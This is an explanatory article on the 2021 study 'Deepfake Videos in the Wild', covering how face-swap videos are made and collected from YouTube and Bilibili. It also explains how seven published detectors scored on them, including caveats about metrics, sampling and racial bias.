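# "Deepfake Videos in the Wild" (2021): what Bimal Viswanath and colleagues measured, and how detectors performed

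## The study's question, and how face-swap videos are made and detected

In the most common kind of deepfake video, a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. For *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues collected 1,869 of these videos that users had posted on YouTube and on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. They ran seven published detectors on them and on about as many real videos. The best detector had an F1 score of 77%, compared with 67% for a program that labels every video fake. Both missed fakes and false alarms lower the F1 score.

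"In the wild" means that internet users made and shared the videos, rather than researchers making them for a dataset. Before this study, developers had mostly tested their detectors on researchers' fakes, often from the same dataset that had supplied the training examples. Pu and colleagues asked how internet users make deepfakes, whether the results differ from researchers' videos, how fast their number is growing, how many people watch them, and whether existing detectors catch them. They considered only face swaps. The field has since widened, and the benchmark *Celeb-DF++* (2025) has 22 forgery methods, some of which change a person's expression or make a face talk. Detection remains hard. The University of Florida (2026) reported that people still detect deepfake videos better than automated tools do, though the tools may now do better on still images.

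Jiameng Pu and Neal Mangaokar jointly led the study. Its last author, Bimal Viswanath, runs a security research group at Virginia Tech. Pu, Mangaokar and two more of the eight authors were students in that group. The other three worked at the University of Virginia, at LUMS in Pakistan and at Facebook. Facebook also made the largest dataset in the study and ran the competition whose winning detector the team tested.

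Pu explained the study's motive in Virginia Tech's *Computer science researchers lead the defense against the dark side of tech*. The group had built a detector using deepfakes it had generated in the lab, and "it came naturally to see if our solution would work" on the internet. Pu did not name the detector, but it was probably the one described in *NoiseScope* (Pu, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020), which looks for the noise pattern that an image-generating network leaves in pictures it has made from scratch. Its design excluded face swaps, so the group could not simply run it on the new videos, and all seven detectors in the 2021 study came from other teams. The group therefore had no detector of its own to favor, which is a common reason for flattering results. It did have a mild incentive to report poor results, since a team that releases a new dataset benefits from showing that it is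 difficult.

### How a face swap works

The *source* is the person whose face goes into the video, and the *target* is the person whose face it replaces. Many of the tools behind internet deepfakes, including the free programs FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab, rely on autoencoders, which are pairs of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt picture matches the original as closely as possible.

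For a swap, the maker trains two autoencoders that share one encoder, $E$, but have separate decoders: $D_S$ for the source and $D_T$ for the target. Given pictures $x$ of the source and $y$ of the target, training pushes

$$D_S(E(x)) \approx x \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_T(E(y)) \approx y.$$

The pictures of the source and target don't have to match in expression or angle. Because the same encoder is used for both people, it tends to record what the two sets have in common (expression, head pose, lighting), while each decoder learns what its own person looks like. The training goal doesn't strictly require this split.

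To swap the faces, the software encodes a frame $y$ of the target, then decodes it with the source's decoder instead of the target's. The result, $D_S(E(y))$, has the source's face with the target's expression and pose.

Several ordinary image-processing steps surround the networks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, describe the usual sequence:

1. Find the target's face in each frame and locate landmarks on it, such as points on the eyebrows and lips.
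2. Use the landmarks to bring the face into a standard position, and crop it.
3. Run the crop through the shared encoder and the source's decoder.
4. Warp the new face back to the position of the old one and trim it with a mask drawn from the landmarks.
5. Smooth the border between the new face and the rest of the frame.

Most of the telltale flaws come from these steps. The basic method typically produces faces of only 64×64 or 128×128 pixels, so a face that fills much of the frame has to be stretched and looks softer than its surroundings. The face's skin color may not match the neck's, and a badly drawn mask can leave a visible edge or part of the original eyebrows. Small errors in the landmarks make the face flicker from frame to frame.

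The method is also slow, because each pair of people needs its own training run. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, put the training time at about a day per pair on one graphics processor. For 857 people there are over 360,000 possible pairs, which would take nearly 1,000 processor-years to train, so the team trained 6,683 pairs and matched people who looked alike. The long training time is one reason why earlier research datasets show so few different people.

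### What a detector does

Most detectors analyze one frame at a time. The software finds the face, crops it with a small margin, and passes the crop to a neural network, which returns a score between 0 (real) and 1 (fake). In *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues found that cropping to the face works better than giving the network the whole image.

To classify a whole video, a detector has to combine the scores of its frames. The simplest method is to average them, which works if every frame contains a swapped face. But if a video has 100 frames, of which 20 contain a swap and score 0.9 while the other 80 are untouched and score 0.1, the average is 0.26, and a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 labels the video real. Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, averaged only the highest-scoring third of the frames, which in this example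 gives about 0.58, so the video is correctly labeled fake. Pu and colleagues adapted that rule for scenes with several people by giving each frame the highest score among its faces. The drawback is that a few badly misjudged frames can now cause a real video to be labeled fake.

The seven detectors fall into two types, based on their training material. Developers train a *supervised* detector on labeled examples of real and fake faces. CapsuleForensics, Xception, MesoNet, Multi-Task and VA are of this type. CapsuleForensics was trained on 2,160 deepfake videos plus 5,320 videos altered by other means, MesoNet on 175 deepfake videos, and VA on seven. The fakes for MesoNet and VA came from YouTube, so at least two of the five were trained on deepfakes from the internet. A general concern about supervised training is that the network may learn the quirks of one forgery tool and miss fakes made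 with another.

FWA and its successor DSP-FWA are the two detectors that Pu and colleagues call *unsupervised*, meaning that their developers used no deepfakes in training. The term is a little misleading, since the networks do learn from labeled examples, with doctored photographs as the fakes. Li and Lyu started with 24,442 real face pictures from the internet. For each batch of training pictures, they picked half at random, shrank or enlarged the face, blurred it slightly, and warped it back into place. This imitates step 4 of a face swap, and the network learns to spot a face whose sharpness doesn't match its surroundings. Since many tools warp a small synthetic face into a larger frame, the cue should carry over from one tool to another, but it should weaken as the tools produce sharper faces.

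### The six research datasets

Pu and colleagues compared the internet videos with six datasets from universities and companies. The sizes below are the ones they list.

| Dataset | Released | Real videos | Origin of the real videos | Fake videos | Forgery method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UADFV | Nov 2018 | 49 | YouTube | 49 | FakeApp |
| DeepFakeTIMIT | Dec 2018 | 320 | VidTIMIT, an older research set | 320 | FaceSwap-GAN |
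| FaceForensics++ | Jan 2019 | 1,000 | YouTube | 1,000 | FaceSwap |
| DFD (Google and Jigsaw) | Sept 2019 | 363 | Paid actors | 3,068 | Not specified |
| Celeb-DF | Nov 2019 | 590 | YouTube | 5,639 | Listed as unknown |
| DFDC (Facebook) | Dec 2019 | 23,654 | Paid actors | 104,500 | Eight methods |

The table's figure for DeepFakeTIMIT covers only one of the two versions that Korshunov and Marcel made in *DeepFakes* (2018). Each version has 320 fakes, one with 64-pixel faces and the other with 128-pixel faces. The FaceForensics++ fakes in the table come from the neural-network tool FaceSwap described above, but Rössler and colleagues call that part of their dataset "DeepFakes" and use "FaceSwap" for a different method, based on conventional computer graphics.

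Celeb-DF's method is better documented than the table suggests. Li and colleagues describe it as the standard autoencoder with larger faces (256×256 pixels), corrected colors, better masks and less flicker. In the extract Rappler published from *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research*, Dufour and Gully (2019) wrote only that Google had used publicly available methods for DFD. DFDC's eight methods include a sharpening filter and a voice swap, neither of which replaces a face.

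The real footage in research datasets is often tidier than what people upload. The people in VidTIMIT face the camera and recite set phrases. Rössler and colleagues screened their YouTube clips by hand, because the forgery methods failed when a face turned too far or something covered it. DFDC is more varied, with actors filmed indoors and outdoors without professional lighting, but its clips last only about ten seconds. Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that the fakes in the earlier datasets looked much worse than those circulating online, and that detectors' high scores on them might mean little in practice. The 2021 study tested this concern directly.

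To get a single point of comparison, Pu and colleagues pooled the six datasets into one sample, DF-R. They drew 500 fake and 500 real videos at random from each dataset, or took all of them if there were fewer. The pool has 2,369 fakes: 500 from each of four datasets, 320 from DeepFakeTIMIT and 49 from UADFV. It also has 2,316 real videos, though the sizes in the table would allow only 2,232, a discrepancy too small to matter much. DFDC has over 100,000 fakes and FaceForensics++ has 1,000, but each contributes 500. A detector's score on DF-R therefore depends partly on how the team mixed the datasets, and the scores on the separate datasets are often more informative.

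### What the scores mean

On a test set of 100 fake and 100 real videos, a detector might flag 80 of the fakes and 40 of the real ones.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged videos that are fake: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of fakes that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of real videos that it wrongly flags: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- **The F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, which is $2PR/(P+R)$. Here it comes to 73%.

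Precision depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among all the videos checked. With 900 real videos instead of 100, the same detector would raise 360 false alarms and 80 correct ones, and its precision would drop from 67% to 18%. Its recall and false-positive rate would not change.

All of these figures also depend on the cutoff above which the detector calls a video fake. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly picked fake scores higher than a randomly picked real video, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real videos score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. Judging single frames from DeepFakeTIMIT, the best version of Li and Lyu's detector had an AUC of 99.9% on the fakes with 64-pixel faces and 93.2% on those with 128-pixel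 faces, so the warping cue did weaken as the faces got sharper.

Pu and colleagues report mainly F1 scores, on test sets that are half fake, and F1 has an awkward property there. A "detector" that calls everything fake catches all 100 fakes and wrongly flags all 100 real videos. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

A detector can therefore score 67% with no ability to tell real from fake, so 67%, rather than zero, is effectively the baseline for judging the study's results. The detector in the example above has some ability to tell them apart, yet it scores only six points higher. Multi-Task, one of the seven detectors, scored 67% on the internet videos by labeling nearly every input "fake", as Pu and colleagues observed.

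A detector that scores slightly under 67% may still be useful. A coin toss scores 50%, but a cautious detector that flags few videos, most of them correctly, can also score below 67% because it misses so many fakes. Precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) distinguish the two. On a half-fake test set, they also give the false-positive rate, $R(1-P)/P$.

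## What the videos collected from YouTube and Bilibili showed

Pu and colleagues collected the videos in February 2020 and named the dataset DF-W. They looked only for "safe for work" material, which excluded pornography.

### How the team found the videos

On YouTube, the team first looked for channels that mainly posted deepfakes. They used nine search terms, mostly general ones such as "deepfake", "faceswap" and "fake video", plus the names of two tools, DeepFaceLab and FakeApp. They listed the channels in the first ten pages of results and added the related channels that YouTube recommended. Another 69 search terms, found with Google Trends, led to no new channels, so the team had probably found most of the channels YouTube's search would show them, though there may have been others it didn't show.

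The team extracted 1,491 links from two Reddit forums about face swaps. Of these, 1,341 led to YouTube and the other 150 led to copies of videos the team had already found there, so Reddit added no videos that were not also on YouTube.

On Bilibili, general search terms mostly returned videos that were also on YouTube, along with tutorials and reaction videos. The team therefore searched for "zao", the name of a Chinese phone app that uses a single photograph to put a user's face into film and television scenes. Few uploaders had posted many of these videos, so the team listed individual videos instead of channels.

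The team had 194 YouTube channels and 1,000 Bilibili videos to check. They first dropped every video whose title and description contained none of the search terms. They checked the rest by hand, looking for a statement in the title, description or comments that the video was a deepfake, and for flicker, warping, distorted features or mismatched lighting. When a fake had no visible flaws, they relied on the title and description. They downloaded the remaining videos at the highest available resolution, except those YouTube didn't offer in their region.

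DF-W has 1,062 videos from 80 YouTube channels and 807 from 477 Bilibili channels. Together they last almost 49 hours and contain 4.8 million frames. Academic researchers can apply for access through Pu's GitHub repository, *jmpu/Webconf21-deepfakes-in-the-wild*. The videos are unedited and all fake, so anyone testing a detector on DF-W has to find real videos elsewhere. By February 2023, more than 60 research groups were using the dataset, according to Virginia Tech.

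### Untouched frames, extra faces and longer videos

In the research datasets, every frame of a fake video contains fake content, but Pu and colleagues found several DF-W videos with swapped faces in only some frames, including a few that were mostly unaltered footage. They couldn't say how common this was because someone would have had to look through millions of frames.

The team estimated the number of faces in each video by running a face-detection program on the frames and taking the highest count from any frame. By this measure, nearly 26% of DF-W videos have more than one face, while 92% to 100% of the videos in each research dataset have only one. Sometimes the maker swapped one face in a group, and sometimes several. The method probably exaggerates the gap a little, because a single false detection turns a one-face video into a two-face video, and long videos offer more chances for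 such errors. But film and television scenes often have several people in them, so most of the gap is probably real.

DF-W videos last 94 seconds on average, compared with 4 to 30 seconds in the research datasets. Nearly 32% are longer than 100 seconds, and no research video is that long. (The team's figures for the short datasets don't quite agree. They write that every UADFV video is under ten seconds, but list an average of 11.55.)

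### Which tools people used

Pu and colleagues report that all 807 Bilibili videos, 43% of DF-W, came from the app Zao. This was almost inevitable because they had searched for "zao", so the result can't be used to judge how popular Zao was relative to other tools. Zao is closed source, and the team didn't know how it works. Its users pick from a stock of scenes that the app provides, so the Bilibili videos may be less varied than one would expect from their number.

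On YouTube, the title or description named a tool for 241 of the 1,062 videos. Of these, 94.2% named DeepFaceLab and the rest named FaceSwap or FakeApp. DeepFaceLab started as an offshoot of FaceSwap, and its developers claimed that people used it for more than 95% of all deepfake videos. Pu and colleagues knew of no research dataset that included its output, although the makers of the DFD dataset hadn't specified their methods. A detector trained on research datasets may therefore have had no training examples from the tool that hobbyists seemed to prefer.

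However, the 94.2% covers only people who named their tool, and DeepFaceLab's users may have been more likely than others to do so. All three tools that turned up were also search terms, which favors them over tools that weren't, though it doesn't obviously favor DeepFaceLab over the other two.

To learn more about the 821 YouTube videos with no named tool, the team trained a classifier to recognize DeepFaceLab's output. They adapted a network that other researchers had designed to identify which image generator had made a picture, and proceeded as follows:

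1. They picked 200 DeepFaceLab videos and 200 videos made with FakeApp, FaceSwap, FaceSwap-GAN or Zao, some of them from research datasets.
2. Because DF-W videos also contain real faces, they ran the detector CapsuleForensics on the faces and kept only those with a score above 0.7.
3. They trained the classifier on 20,000 of these faces, and used 4,000 for adjustments and 4,000 for testing.
4. They set the cutoff to give high precision, so that the classifier would rarely attribute a face to DeepFaceLab wrongly.
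5. They attributed a video to DeepFaceLab if the classifier flagged more than half of its faces.

On the test faces the classifier had 90% precision and 70% recall. It then attributed 243 of the 821 videos, or 29.6%, to DeepFaceLab.

These error rates allow a rough correction. If half of the test faces came from DeepFaceLab, then 90% precision and 70% recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7.8% of the other faces. Let $p$ be the true share of DeepFaceLab videos among the 821. Then

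$$0.70\,p + 0.078\,(1-p) \approx 0.296,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.35$, or about 290 videos. Adding the 227 that named DeepFaceLab brings the total to roughly half of the YouTube videos, far below 94%.

This estimate is loose because it assumes that the error rates for single faces also hold for whole videos, and that the classifier works on tools it wasn't trained on. Pu and colleagues also don't report whether faces from the same video could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, the test scores are probably too high. Still, DeepFaceLab was clearly common on YouTube, and there is little reason to think it was nearly universal.

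### Growth, views and creators

Uploads increased as new tools arrived. YouTube uploads rose slightly in January 2018, when FakeApp came out, and jumped at the start of 2019, when DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap became popular as open-source alternatives. Bilibili uploads rose sharply in September 2019, when Zao went viral in China. A count by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam startup working on detection, supports the general trend. It found that the number of deepfake videos online doubled between December 2018 and July 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The DF-W dates do not reliably show the rate of growth, though, because the team could find only videos still online in February 2020, and older videos had had more time to disappear.

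A few of the videos were very popular. On YouTube, 31 had over 500,000 views and about 69% had over 1,000. On Bilibili, two had over 500,000 views and 27% had over 1,000. Pu and colleagues also compared each video's views with its channel's subscriber count. Views exceeded subscribers for 60% of the YouTube videos and 89% of the Bilibili ones. The team concluded that deepfakes easily spread beyond a channel's own audience. This is a weak test of spread, because even a video with eleven views on a channel with ten subscribers would count. They also gave no figures for ordinary videos, whose views may well exceed subscriber counts too.

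The two platforms seem to have very different deepfake creators. On YouTube, the 16 most active of the 80 channels posted 75% of the videos. On Bilibili, the top 95 of 477 channels posted 49%, and over 90% of channels posted only one or two. Pu and colleagues inferred that defenders have to deal with both a few prolific creators and many occasional ones. That may be true, but the contrast between the platforms comes partly from how they searched. On YouTube they looked for channels that specialized in deepfakes, so they would have missed many people who had posted just one, whereas on Bilibili they listed every video they could find.

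### What the search left out

A video was unlikely to enter DF-W unless somebody had described it as a deepfake. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, object to this way of collecting videos because most deepfakes that pose a security risk are not labeled. They instead used material that people had flagged as possibly manipulated, either on social media or by submitting it to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service whose early users were mainly journalists and fact-checkers. The material came from 88 websites.

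The objection is sound, but DF-W is still good evidence of how hobbyists made face swaps and how their videos differed from researchers' videos. It can't show how often people used deepfakes to deceive. Pu and colleagues argued from the view counts that a misleading deepfake could reach a large audience, but most of these viewers could have known from the title or description that they were watching a face swap. It's also unclear whether undisclosed fakes are easier or harder to detect, since a hobbyist showing off their skill may take more care than a fraudster working quickly. Collecting flagged material, on the other hand, misses any fake so convincing that nobody questions it.

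Excluding pornography removed far more videos. Deeptrace's 2019 count found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. The company barely looked beyond the English-speaking web, so the exact figure is uncertain, but later work also suggests a very large share. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, cite an estimate of 98%. They found 42,986 sexual deepfake videos on that one site in November 2023, 23 times as many videos as in DF-W, with over 1.5 billion views in total. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, but the activity continued elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites and found more sharing of sexual deepfakes than they expected from the trend in other pornography there. On one site, the increase had started before the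 shutdown.

Pu and colleagues warned against treating DF-W as representative of all deepfake videos on the internet, and said there were probably other methods they had found no examples of. They left pornography to future work but hoped that some of their findings would apply to it, since DeepFaceLab's use was almost universal according to the MrDeepFakes forum. For the detector tests, they noted that they couldn't get trained versions of several published detectors, and that the program they used to sort faces by race may have made mistakes.

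### Other collections of internet deepfakes

Two other teams searched for videos labeled as deepfakes. Zi, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *WildDeepfake*, found over 1,200 videos with "deepfake" in the title. They removed those made by conventional editing and those for which they couldn't find the original footage, which left 707. Three trained annotators then labeled the faces, and the team discarded any sequence the annotators disagreed on. The dataset is smaller than DF-W, but it includes real faces from the internet as well as fake ones. Its 7,314 short sequences of cropped faces are also less like the videos a platform would have to check than DF-W's videos are.

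Cho, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, came closest to repeating the 2021 study. Between January and May 2023, they searched four platforms for "deepfake" in English, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and kept 2,000 videos labeled as deepfakes in their titles. Chandra and colleagues use this collection, RWDF-23, to illustrate the problem with labeled videos.

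| Collection | Where the videos came from | How the team found them | Fake videos | Real footage included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DF-W (Pu and colleagues) | YouTube, Bilibili | Search terms, Reddit links | 1,869 | No |
| WildDeepfake (Zi and colleagues) | Various video sites | "Deepfake" in the title | 707 | Yes |
| RWDF-23 (Cho and colleagues) | YouTube, TikTok, Reddit, Bilibili | "Deepfake" in the title, four languages | 2,000 | No |
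| Deepfake-Eval-2024 (Chandra and colleagues) | 88 websites | Users flagged them | 964 | Yes |

Cho and colleagues criticized DF-W as out of date and lacking in variety. Their own collection covered more platforms but came from fewer accounts, 258 compared with DF-W's 557. They identified the tool used for 465 videos, in some cases by asking the uploader or finding a watermark. About 75% of these were made with DeepFaceLab, and the rest with 15 other tools. DeepFaceLab's share was higher, at 94.2%, among DF-W's YouTube videos with a named tool.

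The later collection also supports the finding that a few people post a large share of the videos. US accounts made up only 10% of the uploaders whose country the team could identify, but posted 43% of the videos of known origin. Most videos were entertainment. The team classed 428 as political and found some fraudulent ones, such as videos using Leonardo DiCaprio's face to advertise Russian amusement parks. A fraudster is unlikely to put "deepfake" in the title, so other people had presumably reposted these videos with that label.

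Cho and colleagues found only 9 YouTube videos from 2018 and 137 from 2019, but Pu and colleagues had found 1,062 on the site by February 2020. Both teams saw a jump in 2019, though Cho and colleagues either missed most of the older videos or searched after they had disappeared. Among the people whose faces makers inserted into RWDF-23 videos, about 77% of those whose gender the team could identify were men, whereas 95% of the most frequent targets on the pornographic site MrDeepFakes were women.

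## How existing detectors scored on the collected videos

Pu and colleagues ran the seven detectors as their developers had released them, with no further training. The detectors score individual faces, but a platform needs to know whether a video is fake, so the team had to combine thousands of face scores into one score per video. Their rule for doing this had to account for the untouched frames or multiple people that DF-W videos often contain.

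### The scoring rule

Under the team's rule, a frame gets the score of its most suspicious face, and a video gets the average of its highest-scoring frames. If $f_{i1}, f_{i2}, \dots$ are the scores of the faces in frame $i$, and $T$ is the set of the $n$ highest-scoring frames, then the frame score $s_i$ and the video score $S$ are

$$s_i = \max(f_{i1}, f_{i2}, \dots), \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in T} s_i.$$

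Li and Lyu always averaged the top third of frames, to allow for frames that were hard to judge because of lighting, head movement or something covering the face. Their test videos had a swap in every frame. Pu and colleagues also had to deal with frames that had no swap, so they let the share of frames they averaged vary. In the earlier invented example, where 20 of 100 frames have a swap, averaging the top 20 frames instead of the top third raises the video's score from 0.58 to 0.9.

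A small share also makes false alarms more likely, especially in videos with several people. In another invented example, a detector wrongly scores 5% of real faces at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1. In a real video of one person, about 5 frames in 100 will score 0.9, and the top 20 frames average 0.30. If every frame shows three people and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one face in a frame scores 0.9 is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. The top 20 frames then average 0.66, so a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 labels the video fake. Length can add to the risk because errors tend to come in runs. A video with ten shots is more likely than a video with one to include a shot that the detector misjudges from start to finish, and that shot may supply much of the top 20%.

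For each detector and test set, the team tried using different shares of the highest-scoring frames and reported the result with the best F1 score. For CapsuleForensics and DSP-FWA on DF-W, the best share was generally below about 20%. The printed formula could also mean dropping the lowest-scoring 20%, but the team describes Li and Lyu's top third as 33%, which supports the first reading. Someone using a detector on new videos wouldn't know the best share in advance, so Pu and colleagues rightly call their results optimistic.

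The team adjusted the share of frames in the detectors' favor but evidently didn't do the same for the cutoff between "real" and "fake". A low enough cutoff labels everything fake, so a detector with a tuned cutoff couldn't score much below the 67% baseline. Several did, so some of the detectors might have scored higher with a different cutoff.

FWA's results on UADFV suggest that the choice of cutoff matters. Li and Lyu tested four versions of their detector on whole UADFV videos, and the best three had AUCs of 97.8% to 99.1%, meaning that nearly every fake scored higher than nearly every real video. Pu and colleagues got an F1 score of 83% on almost the same videos, with 74% precision, which implies that FWA wrongly flagged about a third of the real ones. A badly placed cutoff could explain much of the gap, though the setups may have differed in other ways.

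### Results on the internet videos

The team's software found no face in five of the YouTube videos, which left 1,864 fakes to test alongside 1,864 real videos. The table gives the scores on this set, and its last column gives the scores on DF-R, the pooled sample from the six research datasets. The false-positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

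| Detector | F1 on DF-W | Precision on DF-W | Recall on DF-W | False-positive rate on DF-W | F1 on DF-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CapsuleForensics | 77% | 69% | 86% | 39% | 66% |
| DSP-FWA | 76% | 63% | 95% | 56% | 72% |
| MesoNet | 74% | 64% | 87% | 49% | 55% |
| FWA | 73% | 60% | 93% | 62% | 67% |
| Multi-Task | 67% | 51% | 99% | 95% | 67% |
| VA | 67% | 52% | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| Xception | 66% | 67% | 66% | 33% | 60% |

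CapsuleForensics scored highest, ten points above the baseline. It caught 86% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 39% of the real videos. Its one-point lead over DSP-FWA is too small to mean much, and DSP-FWA did better on the YouTube videos (79% against 74%). But DSP-FWA wrongly flagged over half of the real videos, so CapsuleForensics was better at telling real from fake.

Xception labeled about 67% of all the videos correctly, compared with 54% for VA and 52% for Multi-Task, even though it has the lowest F1 score in the table. Its F1 score is low because it flagged relatively few videos as fake. Choosing the share of frames by F1 also favors settings that flag many videos, so a user who cared more about false alarms could probably have found a setting that produced fewer of them but missed more fakes.

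MesoNet's developers had reported 97% accuracy on whole videos, and CapsuleForensics's had reported 92%, but on DF-W the figures work out at about 69% and 74%. Pu and colleagues attributed the poor results to a failure to generalize, meaning the detectors didn't work well on fakes unlike those in their training data.

Another possible explanation for Multi-Task's results is a problem with its cutoff or with how the testers prepared the faces. Its developers trained it on videos from FaceForensics++ and reported accuracies of up to 92%, but in the 2021 test it also flagged nearly all the real videos from that dataset as fake.

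### Results on the research datasets

Six of the seven detectors did worse on DF-R than on the internet deepfakes, and Multi-Task scored 67% on both. This suggests that internet deepfakes are not especially hard to detect. The results for the separate datasets, shown here for four of the detectors, help explain the lower scores on DF-R.

| F1 score on | CapsuleForensics | Xception | MesoNet | DSP-FWA |
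| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceForensics++ | 95% | 100% | 67% | 93% |
| UADFV | 67% | 94% | 37% | 86% |
| DFD | 77% | 84% | 67% | 76% |
| DFDC | 63% | 42% | 54% | 82% |
| Celeb-DF | 57% | 38% | 50% | 61% |
| DeepFakeTIMIT | 53% | 0% | 11% | 78% |

CapsuleForensics and Xception both did best on FaceForensics++, the dataset their developers had used for training. The test used half of that dataset's fakes, probably including many from the detectors' training data, so these high scores may be inflated. On DeepFakeTIMIT, Xception caught none of the 320 fakes.

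MesoNet's results support the same conclusion. Its developers had trained it on deepfakes from YouTube, so the research datasets were less familiar to it. It scored 19 points higher on DF-W than on DF-R, the largest difference for any of the seven detectors.

The detectors therefore struggled mainly with videos from outside their training data, regardless of the source. Chandra and colleagues later argued that academic test sets don't represent the deepfakes people encounter. The 2021 results suggest that these datasets didn't represent one another well either.

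DSP-FWA had the most even results of the four, with at least 61% on every dataset. Pu and colleagues were surprised that the two detectors trained without deepfakes matched the others. They suggested that training on imitations of a common flaw had helped these two detect unfamiliar fakes. This seems plausible for DSP-FWA on DFDC, where it caught 85% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 23% of the real videos. But on Celeb-DF it flagged about as many real videos as fakes, so the advantage did not hold across datasets.

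### Where the real videos came from

All 1,864 real videos in the DF-W test came from the six research datasets, in proportion, according to the team's note in the dataset's GitHub repository, *Deepfakes in the Wild* (2021). The test on "internet videos" therefore compared fakes from YouTube and Bilibili with real videos that researchers had recorded or selected from YouTube.

As a result, the study never measured how often the detectors would flag ordinary uploads. The rate could well be higher than the table suggests, because ordinary uploads include long videos with many shots and several people, where the scoring rule is most likely to give false alarms. Compression, filters and poor lighting may also cause errors. But some kinds of ordinary video may be easier for the detectors than the research clips.

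The choice of real videos may also have made the detectors look better at catching internet fakes. Many DF-W videos are long or show several people. Under the team's rule, such a video may get a high score because of an untouched face or a badly lit scene, which counts as a correct detection because the video is fake. The real videos were mostly short clips, so they had fewer chances of getting a high score by accident. This could partly explain why most detectors did better on DF-W than on DF-R. Running the detectors on real videos from YouTube and Bilibili, matched for length and number of faces, would have shown whether it did.

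The comparison between DF-W and DF-R has another weakness. CapsuleForensics's false-positive rate works out at about 39% on DF-W and 59% on DF-R, even though both tests used real videos from the same six datasets. The team chose the share of frames separately for each test set, which may explain some of the gap. Small differences in F1 between the two columns therefore don't mean much, but the conclusion that the detectors did poorly on unfamiliar research videos doesn't depend on them.

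### Misses by tool

Pu and colleagues then looked at which fakes CapsuleForensics and DSP-FWA had missed, sorted by the tool that made them.

| Tool | Missed by CapsuleForensics | Missed by DSP-FWA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFaceLab | 12% | 1% |
| Zao | 12% | 10% |
| FaceSwap | 36% | 0% |
| FakeApp | 33% | 0% |
| Unknown | 20% | 4% |

The team concluded that CapsuleForensics works better on DeepFaceLab and Zao videos than on those from FaceSwap and FakeApp. But only 14 videos in DF-W were identified as made with FaceSwap or FakeApp, and the percentages are consistent with 4 misses out of 11 for FaceSwap and 1 out of 3 for FakeApp. Five misses are too few to establish a pattern. The pattern would also be strange, since the deepfakes in CapsuleForensics's training data came from FaceSwap.

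The Zao figures are more reliable because they come from 807 videos. DSP-FWA missed about 80 of these, a much higher rate than for videos made with any other tool. Zao may leave less of the mismatch in sharpness that DSP-FWA is designed to detect, but this is a guess because the app's method is unpublished. DSP-FWA's low miss rates for the other tools are less impressive because it also flagged more than half of the real videos.

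The team made saliency maps, which mark the pixels in a face image that contributed most to CapsuleForensics' score. Maps for faces labeled fake more often had no recognizable pattern, while maps for real faces correctly labeled real more often highlighted the edge of the face. These correlations come from a few hundred hand-labeled maps and don't establish what caused the detector's errors.

### Results by race

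Pu and colleagues also checked CapsuleForensics for racial bias, because other researchers had found such bias in face-recognition networks. They took up to ten faces from each video in the YouTube part of the test and grouped them by race using DeepFace, a program that estimates race from a picture of a face. They dropped every face that DeepFace classified with less than 95% confidence, then balanced the numbers of real and fake faces within each group.

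CapsuleForensics had an F1 score of 48% on 464 Asian faces, 72% on 800 Caucasian faces and 74% on 416 Black faces. Each figure is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting fakes and one for spotting real faces, so the 67% baseline doesn't apply. On this measure, labeling everything fake scores 33% and tossing a coin scores 50%, so CapsuleForensics did about as well as chance on the Asian faces.

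A gap of 24 points is too large to dismiss, but the test has several weaknesses:

- With up to ten faces from one video, the 464 Asian faces could come from fewer than 50 videos.
- The team checked DeepFace's accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas a swapped face may mix the features of two people.
- If the real faces came from the research datasets, as in the main test, the groups may differ in which datasets their faces came from as well as in race.
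- The team didn't report whether the errors on Asian faces were mostly missed fakes or false alarms, which would harm people in different ways.

Pu and colleagues wanted to know whether the training data explained their result, but too few FaceForensics++ faces passed DeepFace's confidence test, so they left the cause to future work. In *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, Trinh and Liu (2021) had three people label that dataset by hand and found that 61.7% of its real videos show Caucasian people and under 5% show African or Indian people. But a shortage of training examples can't easily explain Pu and colleagues' result, because CapsuleForensics did slightly better on Black faces than on Caucasian ones.

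Trinh and Liu suggest a more specific cause. Of the 66 FaceForensics++ fakes that use an Asian woman's face, 40 put it on a Caucasian woman, and only 7% put it on another Asian woman. A network trained on these videos might learn to associate Asian features with forgery, and would then give more false alarms on real videos of Asian people.

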